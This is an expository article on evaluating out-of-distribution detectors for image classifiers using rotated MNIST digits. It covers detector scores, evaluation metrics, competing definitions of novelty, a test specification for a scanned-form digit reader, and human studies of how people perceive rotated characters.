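# Testing whether out-of-distribution detectors respond to shifts that people find meaningful, such as rotated digits

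## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and why digits are rotated to test it

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, and people can rely on its answers only for pictures that resemble those examples. An out-of-distribution detector is a second program, often just a short calculation on the classifier's outputs, that should warn when an input differs from the training examples. Inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, or if the person running a test decides to count them as ID. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source, or if the tester decides that the detector should flag them.

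Safety engineers want these warnings for systems that act in the world with little supervision. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for European roads that encounters a Chinese sign. The car needs to detect that the sign is outside what the reader was designed to handle.

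An input may count as different from the training data because it is improbable given that data, because the classifier gets it wrong, or because it looks strange to a person. It can have any one of these properties without the others. Rotating handwritten digits is an easy way to find out which of them a detector responds to.

### The digits and the classifier

The digits nearly always come from MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the images to their writers. Some were US Census Bureau employees, whose digits are comparatively clean, and others were high school students, whose digits are harder to read. The makers of MNIST put digits from both groups in both the training and test sets. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of gravity at the middle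 of the larger frame, which leaves an empty margin around it. Classifying the digits is easy by modern standards. Yadav and Bottou retrained a small network of 1990s design, and it got about 0.8% of the test digits wrong.

For any image $x$, such a network computes ten numbers called logits, $z_0(x)$ to $z_9(x)$, one per digit. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

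The ten probabilities always add up to one, and the network outputs the digit with the largest. It has no option for "not a digit", so it labels even a photograph of a shoe or random static as a digit. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the classifier gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

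### A score and a threshold

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines a detector as a function that maps an image to a score, plus a threshold that turns the score into a decision. In the formulas below, a higher score $s(x)$ means that the image $x$ is more out-of-distribution, and the detector flags $x$ when $s(x)$ exceeds the threshold. Many papers instead give higher scores to in-distribution images, so several of these formulas have the opposite sign from the originals.

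The threshold normally comes from ID data alone, since nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will look like. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to score a reference set of ID images, sort the scores, and set the threshold so that a chosen fraction of them lies above it. That fraction is the false alarm rate the user will accept.

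Detectors differ mainly in the score. The oldest standard one is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability, here with its sign turned:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

The score rises as the classifier's highest class probability falls. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper also introduced the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its baseline was still hard to beat five years later.

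Softmax throws something away, however. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all ten changes nothing. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level:

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

The energy score is high when the image produces little evidence for any class. In a classifier with two classes, logits of 10 and 5 give the same top probability as logits of 6 and 1, about 0.993, but the energies are about −10.0 and −6.0. Liu and colleagues show a real case with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One CIFAR-10 picture got a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while one picture of a house number got 0.99 and −7.11. New detectors still use the score. *TriScore* (2026), for example, combines it with two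 other signals, after subtracting the average logit that each class receives on ID data.

Another family looks one step earlier in the network, at the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. These are the image's features, $f(x)$, and they place it at a point in a space of many dimensions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance:

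$$s(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of training class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class average, and a step counts for more in a direction in which training images hardly vary. The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on learned features and it failed, so they dropped the clouds and measured the distance to actual training images:

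$$s(x) = \lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad u(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert_2}$$

The nearest-neighbor score is the distance from the test image's feature vector to the $k$-th closest training image's feature vector, with all vectors scaled to length one. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.

A generative model needs no classifier. It learns a probability density $p_\theta(x)$ over whole images, and the obvious score is

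$$s(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

which is high for images to which the model gives little density. This looks like the most direct measure of "unlike the training data" that one could ask for, yet *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that likelihoods alone cannot pick out the training set or inputs like it. The models in its experiments appeared to capture low-level statistics of the pixels and to miss what the pictures showed.

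The last family asks for several predictions and measures how far they spread. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it running at test time and pass the same image through $T$ times. With $\bar p$ for the average prediction, a simple score is the variance:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p^{(t)}(x) - \bar p(x) \rVert^2$$

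It is high when the answer depends on which units happened to be off. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead train $M$ separate networks from different random starting points, five by default, and define their disagreement as

$$s(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(x)\,\Vert\,\bar p(x)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The score is zero when all the networks give identical predictions.

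### AUROC and FPR95

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives four clean digits scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four rotated digits scores of 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 6. Pairing each rotated digit with each clean one gives 16 pairs. The rotated digit at 2.5 scores higher than two clean digits, the one at 3.5 scores higher than three, and those at 5 and 6 score higher than all four. The rotated digit therefore has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, which is an AUROC of about 0.81.

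AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 0.90 for telling MNIST digits from the Gaussian noise that got 91% confidence. The AUROC could be that high because most real digits got even higher confidence than the noise.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where a "positive" is an input judged to be ID. The example has only four clean scores, so accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all four, which puts the threshold at 4. The rotated digits that score 2.5 and 3.5 fall below it and are accepted as ID, so the FPR95 is 0.5.

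The two measures can disagree about which detector is better. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, with pictures of textures as the OOD set, energy had a better FPR95 than softmax (53% against 59%) but a worse AUROC (0.85 against 0.89). Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms for every OOD input. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) therefore reports, instead of AUROC, average precision, which falls when a larger share of alarms are false.

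### Changes of meaning and changes of look

The literature distinguishes two kinds of shift between training and test data. One is covariate shift, in which the input looks different but its correct label stays the same, so $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. With digits, a 3 written with a thicker pen or leaning ten degrees further than usual is a covariate shift, because it is still a 3.

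Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows, usually to a class absent from training. For a digit classifier, the letter A is a semantic shift, and so is a 7 if the classifier learned only the other nine digits. Researchers disagree about which of the two kinds of shift a detector should flag.

An image's meaning can change without its appearance changing much. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on MNIST and showed it letters from notMNIST, a set of typeface characters in the same format. The networks agreed with one another most on the letter I, which is not an MNIST class but looks much like a 1. A person without context might well read it as a 1 too.

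### What another dataset can show

The usual test uses a second dataset as the OOD class. Researchers train a model on one dataset, score test images from both, and report how well the scores separate them. Hendrycks and Gimpel established this approach, testing an MNIST classifier against Omniglot's handwritten characters from many alphabets, notMNIST letters, greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and two kinds of noise. The softmax score's AUROC ranged from 0.85 for notMNIST to 0.99 for uniform noise.

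A common choice today is *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), which holds 70,000 pictures of clothing and other fashion products in ten categories, in the same format as MNIST. Detectors score close to perfectly on this pair. In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) trained two modern image networks on MNIST and tried several detectors on each. With Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set, softmax scored 0.983 on one network and 0.995 on the other, and the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances scored above 0.999 on both.

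A near-perfect score doesn't establish that these detectors can tell a shoe from a 7. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) shows that the two datasets are linearly separable, which means that a single weighted sum of the pixel values, with one cut-off, sorts every image correctly without any notion of shoes or digits. A given detector may not use this shortcut, but one that did would get the same near-perfect score as one that responded to the objects themselves, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

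Kuan and Mueller's own results are a further reason for caution. When they swapped the roles, training on clothes and treating digits as OOD, the softmax AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.737 on the first network and from 0.995 to 0.914 on the second. A person would find the two sets exactly as different as before, so the score doesn't measure how different the pictures look.

Which detector looks better can also depend on the OOD set used to test it. Sun and colleagues compared detectors on one CIFAR-10 network, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images. The Mahalanobis detector did better than nearest-neighbour distance on house numbers, missing 9% of them compared with 28%, but worse on photographs of places, missing 84% compared with 48%.

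Part of the trouble is that two datasets differ in many ways at once. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, criticise the standard large-scale benchmarks for this, because the new classes also come in a new style of picture. Ahmed and Courville suspect that the field may only be getting better at recognising the quirks of how each dataset was collected, and report that very trivial baselines do reasonably well on the usual benchmarks. They recommend holding out a class. On MNIST, this means training ten classifiers, each without one of the digits, and testing whether each flags the digit it never saw. All the images then come from the same dataset, so the collection quirks mostly cancel out. However, this design gives no control over the size of the change, because a digit is either included in the training set or left out.

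### What rotation adds

Rotation supplies that control. The tester takes a digit that the classifier handles correctly and turns it by 5 degrees, then 10, then 20, up to a full circle. The writer, the pen and the shape of the stroke stay the same, although redrawing the pixels can slightly distort the image, and most MNIST digits have enough empty margin to be turned without being cut off. The tester then plots the detector's score, or the share of digits it flags, against the angle. This curve shows where the detector begins to react and whether it reacts more to larger turns, which a single AUROC between two datasets cannot show. In a 2015 paper, Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 to see how a network's uncertainty changed with the angle.

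Researchers can also check how rotation affects a reader by showing people the rotated digit and asking which digit they see. At small angles there is little doubt about the answer, because ordinary handwriting leans by a few degrees. At 180 degrees the answer depends on the digit. A 0 still looks like a 0, a 6 looks like a 9, and a 4 is recognisable as an upside-down 4. The angle alone therefore doesn't determine which of these the detector should flag.

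## Deciding which changes the detector should flag

Before rotating any digits, a tester has to write down which rotated digits a good detector would flag. The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) does not settle this. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, notes that earlier work, including the field's founding papers, never defined which data count as OOD relative to a given training distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, leaves the choice to the application. It counts an input as OOD for most tasks if its label is absent from the training data, but says any change in the inputs should count for a program that plays one game and cannot transfer to another.

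Unless testers write down which changes the detector should flag, the same result can support opposite conclusions. For example, if a detector doesn't flag a 4 rotated by 40 degrees, a tester who wanted an alarm would record a miss, while one who thinks a tilted 4 is still a 4 would record a success.

### Three kinds of novelty

An input has statistical novelty if it is improbable or atypical under the training distribution. It has task-relevant novelty if it differs from the training data in a way that changes or degrades the model's predictions. It has human-judged novelty if people see it as a different thing, as unreadable, or as an odd example of something familiar. A 4 lying on its side probably has all three kinds of novelty for a classifier trained on upright digits, but it is easy to make digits that have only one.

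A narrow 0 rotated by 40 degrees is statistically novel, because few people slant a 0 that far. A person still reads it easily as a 0, and if the classifier also labels it 0 as confidently as before, the image is new only in this statistical sense.

A slight rotation can produce task-relevant novelty alone. Suppose a 4 has a nearly closed top, and the classifier only narrowly labels it a 4. Rotating it by 5 degrees leaves it well within the usual range of handwriting, and a person still sees the same 4, but the rotation may change the classifier's answer to 9.

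Changing the training set can produce inputs that are novel only by human judgment. If a classifier learns from digits at every angle, an upside-down 4 is as common in its training data as an upright one and the classifier can read both, but a person still finds the upside-down 4 odd.

Networks can also fail on inputs that people find ordinary. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) trained networks on MNIST digits copied at evenly spaced angles, but left out the upright copies of one class, such as the 4s. The networks then failed to recognize those upright digits. Training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did.

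A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is harder to classify, but it is an ordinary image because it looks like a 9. Its probability $p(x)$ is normal, and only its probability given the label 6, $p(x \mid y = 6)$, is tiny. A detector receives the image without the label, so it cannot reliably flag rotated 6s without also flagging many real 9s.

### Only changes of meaning

Ahmed and Courville hold that a detector should flag only semantic shifts. If a new camera or a compression artefact confuses a classifier, they want the classifier made more robust rather than the input flagged. They argue that an object recogniser that becomes less certain about a familiar object in an unfamiliar place has learned to rely on the place, so requiring this uncertainty would favour biased models.

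Whether a change is semantic depends on the task. In their example, a bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but it should make no difference to a program that recognises objects. Similarly, on this view, a digit reader doesn't need to flag a 4 turned by 40 degrees, but a program that checks whether people have put their forms into the scanner straight does.

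Ahmed and Courville applied their held-out-class test to CIFAR-10 and to STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. They also made five harder sets from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each of these sets contains several kinds of one thing (hounds, cars, snakes, spiders or fungi), with one kind held out. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of anomalies in the test, which is about 10% when one class in ten is held out.

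The softmax score averaged 35% on CIFAR-10. It did best with deer held out (49%) and worst with automobiles held out (14%), perhaps because trucks stayed in the training set. It averaged 21% on STL-10 and scored 21% on the spiders, where guessing would score 17%.

The researchers then trained the networks on a second task, predicting how far a picture had been rotated. Average precision on CIFAR-10 rose to 40%, and accuracy on the known classes rose from 96.0% to 96.8%. Better accuracy alone did not raise average precision. When they instead hid a random patch near the centre of each training picture, accuracy rose to 96.3% but average precision fell to 34%.

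The distinction between a change in meaning and a change in appearance is less clear than Ahmed and Courville's position requires. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat would count as another animal even though it belongs to a new class. Rotation can change only a digit's appearance at first and then its meaning, since a 6 rotated by 20 degrees is still a 6 but becomes a 9 at 180.

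There is also the practical objection that Ahmed and Courville describe the classifier engineers ought to build, while a detector has to protect users of the existing one. If the existing classifier misreads 4s rotated by 40 degrees and the detector doesn't flag them, users will get the wrong digits.

### Wherever the classifier is wrong

Advocates of failure detection start from those wrong digits. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs that it gets right:

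$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. The ideal detector flags exactly the inputs outside $D_f$. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) and *TrustLoRA* (2025) set the same goal for images that have changed in look or content. The detector should accept a correct prediction even if the image looks unusual, and it should reject every error on a known class and every image of a new class.

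Guérin and colleagues argue that nobody can say where "in-distribution" ends. When they brightened CIFAR-10 pictures step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No brightness level is an obvious place to start calling the pictures out-of-distribution. They add that only the training images are in-distribution beyond dispute.

They also simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true ID and OOD labels, and tested it on 27 OOD sets with two networks each. When the OOD images came from new classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median experiment, because the remaining errors were on ordinary ID images, which it accepted. With blurred, brightened or pixelated images, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

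This rule is attractive for rotated digits because nobody needs to choose an angle. The tester runs the classifier, and the detector should flag every digit that the classifier gets wrong. However, which digits should be flagged then depends on the classifier. A 4 rotated by 40 degrees may need to be flagged for one classifier but count as a false alarm for another that was trained on tilted digits. Guérin and colleagues accept this because their aim is to stop errors, but it makes failure detection a poor test of whether a detector responds to changes that people find meaningful.

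A classifier can also be right for a bad reason. One that answers 1 for any long thin stroke will correctly read a 1 lying on its side, but it will also read a dash as a 1. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) addresses this risk in aircraft that locate the runway by camera. It proposes discarding even a confident prediction if the model's internal features lack the content its predictions normally depend on.

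Yang and colleagues add that some users want to find new classes, for instance to collect examples and train the model on them. For those users, flagging a badly written 4 is a distraction.

### What a person would expect

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, want a flag wherever the model's prediction departs from what a person would expect, and no flag where the two agree. They measure success with a detection error rate:

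$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\text{correct predictions rejected} + \text{wrong predictions accepted}}{\text{all test images}}$$

Suppose a classifier reads 70 of 100 tilted digits correctly, and the detector flags 10 of those 70 and 18 of the 30 misread ones. The detector has rejected 10 correct predictions and accepted 12 wrong ones, so its DER is 22%. A detector that flagged nothing would have a DER of 30%, the classifier's error rate, so a DER means little unless the tester also reports the classifier's accuracy.

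Zhu and colleagues compared nine detectors on 45 ImageNet classifiers and eight test sets. Four sets contained new classes, and the other four showed known classes in ordinary photographs, a fresh collection, corrupted copies, and drawings and other artistic versions. No detector consistently beat the plain softmax score by a clear margin. On the VGG19 network, with a threshold that accepted 99% of the training images it had classified correctly, softmax had an average DER (lower is better) of 31.8%, compared with 34.1% for energy and 73.0% for Mahalanobis distance. At a 95% threshold, energy did slightly better than softmax, with 21.3% against 21.8%.

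The definition of ID made a large difference. On another network, when all validation images counted as ID, softmax's FPR95 was 27.5 percentage points worse than that of GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients. When only correctly classified images counted, softmax's was 16.6 points better. Softmax tends to give misclassified images low confidence, so accepting them requires a looser threshold, which lets more OOD images through.

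Despite the name of their evaluation, Zhu and colleagues used the labels that human annotators had already given the images rather than asking people what they expected. In practice, their rule is therefore the same as failure detection. This hardly matters for a blurred photograph of a dog. But a 6 turned by 180 degrees keeps its label of 6. If the classifier answers 9, the detector is supposed to flag the image, even though a person who saw only the turned image would also have said 9. To apply the idea to rotated digits, a tester needs labels from people who have seen only the rotated images.

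### Outside the range a model was built for

Other researchers want detectors to flag some changes that don't affect the label. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts a dog as OOD if its breed was missing from the training set, even though "dog" is a known class. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) aims to detect covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends flagging ink marks on photographs of skin, because a classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink.

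Safety engineers have another reason to flag a change, which applies even when the model is right. They write down an operational design domain, meaning the conditions they designed a system to work in, and reject whatever falls outside it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, do this for a model that finds the runway during landing. The aircraft may roll up to 10 degrees either way, its nose may point between 0 and 8 degrees down, and its heading may be off by up to 10 degrees, with similar limits on its position. The model might well find the runway at a roll of 15 degrees, but nobody designed it for that, so the system should not use it there. An outside body can also verify and certify a check that uses fixed limits.

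The declared range does not have to match the training data. When Dario and colleagues checked their training images against their own limits, only 64% fell within them, and they removed the rest before training.

Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet worked on both this paper and the 2022 one, which argued that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch. The newer framework keeps error detection as its last step but adds two earlier checks, one for the declared range and one for resemblance to the training data. By its definitions, the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores are not OOD detectors, because they depend on how the model processes the image. An alarm from one of them could be caused by an unusual input or by the model misinterpreting a normal one.

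The obvious drawback is that the system rejects correct answers. If the limit for a digit reader is 15 degrees and the classifier reads 4s perfectly at 30, every 4 at 30 degrees goes to a person unnecessarily. The engineers can fix this by testing the classifier at 30 degrees and then raising the limit. Measuring the angle is a harder problem. An aircraft has instruments that measure its roll, but a detector that receives only a cropped digit has to infer the angle from the picture, which is impossible for a round 0.

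### How published tests label rotated digits

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, count a rotated digit as ID at every angle. They want detectors to adapt when a system's surroundings change gradually, as when a car drives from day into night. In their Rotation MNIST benchmark, rotating the digits represents a change in camera position. The model learns from labelled upright digits and unlabelled digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. It is then tested at ten successive angles from 120 to 174 degrees, with 100 digits to adapt to at each angle. The OOD images, also rotated, are notMNIST letters and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs.

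| Method | AUROC, letters | AUROC, photographs | Rotated digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no adaptation | 0.769 | 0.901 | 25.6% |
| Energy, no adaptation | 0.926 | 0.975 | 25.6% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.965 | 0.989 | 35.6% |

The last column affects how to interpret the other two, because even the best method misread almost two thirds of the digits that the detector was supposed to accept under the benchmark. Rotated 6s and 9s explain some of those errors, but those two digits make up only about a fifth of MNIST. Someone who thinks detectors should catch classification failures would want every misread digit flagged, and would score the same detector very differently.

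The two goals also conflicted during training. Wu and colleagues' method includes a step that trains the model to separate digits from artificial OOD examples. When they introduced this step a third of the way through training, the AUROC against letters rose to 0.997, but the model read only 28.7% of the digits. When they introduced it four fifths of the way through, the AUROC was 0.953 and the model read 35.9%.

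In other work, whether a rotated digit counts as out-of-distribution depends on the angles seen in training for that digit. One training set in *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries* (2023) contains 0s to 4s rotated by up to 60 degrees and 5s to 9s rotated by up to 90 degrees, so a 3 rotated by 75 degrees is out-of-distribution, while a 7 rotated by the same angle is in-distribution.

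Which changes a detector should flag also depends on whether it judges inputs one at a time or together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* (2024) decides whether a whole batch of data is OOD. With digits, a lean of a few degrees is harmless in a single image, but if a whole batch leans the same way, something about the source has probably changed. Comparing AUROCs from tests that label rotated digits differently therefore doesn't show which detector handles rotation better.

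### A specification for a digit reader

Suppose an office scans handwritten forms and a classifier reads the digits. The classifier was trained on upright MNIST digits, the scanner can skew a page by up to 15 degrees, and a clerk checks every digit that the detector flags. The table shows what the detector should do. Angles apply both clockwise and counterclockwise, and the test excludes combinations that the table does not list.

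| Transformation | Digit | Angle | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9 | 0° | Must not flag | This is the input the classifier was built for. |
| Rotation | 0–9, read correctly | Up to 15° | Must not flag | The scanner produces this much skew in normal use. |
| Rotation | 0–9, misread | Up to 15° | Either is acceptable | A flag prevents an error, but the remedy is a better classifier. |
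| Rotation | 0–9 | 15° to 60° | Either is acceptable | Writers slant their digits by different amounts, so the limit is blurred. |
| Rotation | 1–9 | 60° to 120° | Must flag | The page is far outside the declared range, so even a correct reading is untested. |
| Rotation | 0 | 60° to 120° | Either is acceptable | A round 0 looks unchanged, while a narrow one lies on its side. |
| Rotation | 0, 1, 8 | 180° | Must not flag | The result looks much like the same digit upright. |
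| Rotation | 6, 9 | 180° | Either is acceptable | The image alone does not show whether it is a turned 6 or an ordinary 9. |
| Rotation | 2, 5 | 180° | Either is acceptable | Some handwritten forms survive the turn and others do not, so people should judge them first. |
| Rotation | 3, 4, 7 | 180° | Must flag | The digit is visibly upside down. |
| Replacement by the letter A | Any | 0° | Must flag | None of the ten answers is correct. |
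| Replacement by the letter O | 0 | 0° | Either is acceptable | Without context, people cannot tell it from a 0. |

A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ordinary digits still flags one in twenty of them, so "must not flag" has to be defined as a rate. For digits turned by 10 degrees, the detector meets the specification if it flags them about as often as upright ones.

If someone feeds a page in upside down, the classifier may read 6s as 9s, and the detector may have no basis for flagging them. The row for 6 and 9 doesn't cover this danger, so the office needs a separate check, such as whether the form's printed text is the right way up.

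The tester should settle the table before computing any scores, because a tester who has seen the scores may be tempted to move an angle the detector handled badly into "either is acceptable". The table also depends on how the classifier will be used. If the digits came from a handheld camera that might be at any angle, the 4 on its side would move from "must flag" to "must not flag", and the engineers would first have to train a classifier that can read it.

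## Finding out what people see in a rotated digit

The specification for the office's digit reader is based on the assumption that people find an upside-down 4 strange, and it leaves upside-down 2s and 5s for them to judge. Nobody has yet checked how people see any of these digits. The MNIST labels don't include this information, so the tester has to ask people. Psychologists have studied for decades how people read rotated characters, and their results help in deciding what to ask.

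### Naming a character and telling it from its mirror image

Cooper and Shepard (1973), in *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, showed eight people the characters G, J, R, 2, 5 and 7, turned in steps of 60 degrees. Half the characters were mirror images, and viewers pressed one button for "normal" and another for "backward". They took about 500 milliseconds when the character was upright and about 1,000 when it was upside down. Clockwise and counterclockwise turns slowed them equally, and the first 60 degrees added less time than the last 60.

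Cooper and Shepard's explanation is mental rotation, in which the viewer imagines the character turning until it is upright, then compares it with a remembered normal one. People who know the next character and its angle should be able to rotate it in advance, so the researchers sometimes showed an outline of the character for two seconds and then an arrow giving its angle for one second. Decisions then took about 400 milliseconds at every angle. When the arrow appeared for only a tenth of a second, the angle affected decision times about as much as it did without any warning.

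Rotation slows people less when they name a character than when they decide whether it is a mirror image. In *Decisions about identity and orientation of rotated letters and digits* (Corballis, Zbrodoff and colleagues, 1978), eight students named the same six characters aloud. For normal characters, the angle had no statistically significant effect on naming time, and no student made more than three errors in 144 trials. Backward characters took about 40 milliseconds longer to name, and the angle affected them only until the students had some practice. In an earlier experiment with the same characters and equipment, mirror-image decisions had taken about 890 milliseconds for upright characters and 1,370 for upside-down ones.

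Corballis and colleagues suggest that people first form a description of how a shape's parts relate to one another, which hardly depends on the angle. A 7 has a long stroke and a short one that meet at a corner, which is enough to name it however it is turned. A backward 7 has the same features, so people apparently have to imagine the 7 upright to tell whether the short stroke points the correct way.

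Another of their experiments compared recognising a character with judging its angle. Twelve students looked for a particular character at any angle, and twelve looked for a particular angle whatever the character. The first group took 604 milliseconds on average to identify an upside-down character, while the second took 742 milliseconds to decide that an upright character was upright. The researchers tentatively concluded that people usually know which character they are looking at before they know how it is turned, though they were cautious because judging an angle may be the harder task.

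These results cover only part of the problem with MNIST, because the six characters were printed and none of them turns into another when rotated. Corballis and colleagues point out that people can't tell b, d, p and q apart without knowing which way is up, and the same is true of 6 and 9.

Recognising pictures of objects depends on the angle more than recognising characters does. In *The time to name disoriented natural objects* (Jolicoeur, 1985), sixteen students named watercolour drawings, and on first viewing they took 129 milliseconds longer when the drawing was upside down. The delay shrank as they saw the same objects again. In a later experiment, people practised on one set of drawings for five rounds. When they switched to a new set, the angle slowed them as much as it had at the start. Jolicoeur also asked people whether a drawn object would face left or right if it were upright.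 They got 2.8% of upright drawings wrong and 18.8% of upside-down ones.

Up to 120 degrees, the naming delay was about as large as the delay in the left-or-right task, so Jolicoeur suggested that people might also name new drawings by mental rotation. In a 1998 experiment, Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson found evidence against this. Making the object appear to turn changed how long people took to decide left or right, but not how long they took to name it.

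Angle does affect how accurately people name single characters when they see them only briefly. Jolicoeur describes an experiment with Landau in which a masking pattern quickly replaced each character, and people's errors rose linearly with the character's angle. A character may take less than 40 milliseconds to identify, so even if rotation slowed identification by a large proportion, the delay would barely show in ordinary naming times. Koriat and Norman (1989) note that rotating words or sentences greatly impairs reading, although rotating single characters hardly does. People might therefore find a whole upside-down account number harder to read than tests on single digits suggest.

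### Three questions about one image

The naming experiments asked people which character they saw. A tester may also want to know whether people can read the image and whether it looks unusual to them. The table gives the expected answers for four images.

| Image | Which digit is this? | Can you read it? | Does it look unusual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turned by 10° | 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 turned by 180° | 4 | Yes | Yes |
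| 6 turned by 180° | 9 | Yes | No |
| Scrawl that could be a 3, 5 or 8 | A guess | No | Yes |

A single score for human-judged novelty would mix these answers. People can read the upside-down 4 but find it odd, so a detector that doesn't flag it matches their judgment of legibility but not of oddness. People confidently read the upside-down 6 as a 9 and see nothing odd about it, although the writer meant a 6.

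Hock and Tromley (1978), in *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness*, found that some letters look upright over a wide range of angles and others only over a narrow one. Digits probably vary too, so the tester should ask people about each digit separately instead of choosing one angle at which all ten become "unusual".

### People and networks on objects in unusual poses

Human answers cost money, so a tester might hope to get the same answers from a large image model. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested how closely people and neural networks agree. They rendered 51 kinds of object from 3D models, upright and in unusual poses, and asked 24 people and a range of networks to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

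| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With only 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly on unusual poses as the classifiers. To find out whether they also failed on the same pictures, the researchers used a measure called error consistency:

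$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would match on 58% of pictures by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they match on 79%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The classifiers' errors were more consistent with one another than with those of hurried people. A classifier with human-like accuracy could therefore still give a tester the wrong labels for individual pictures.

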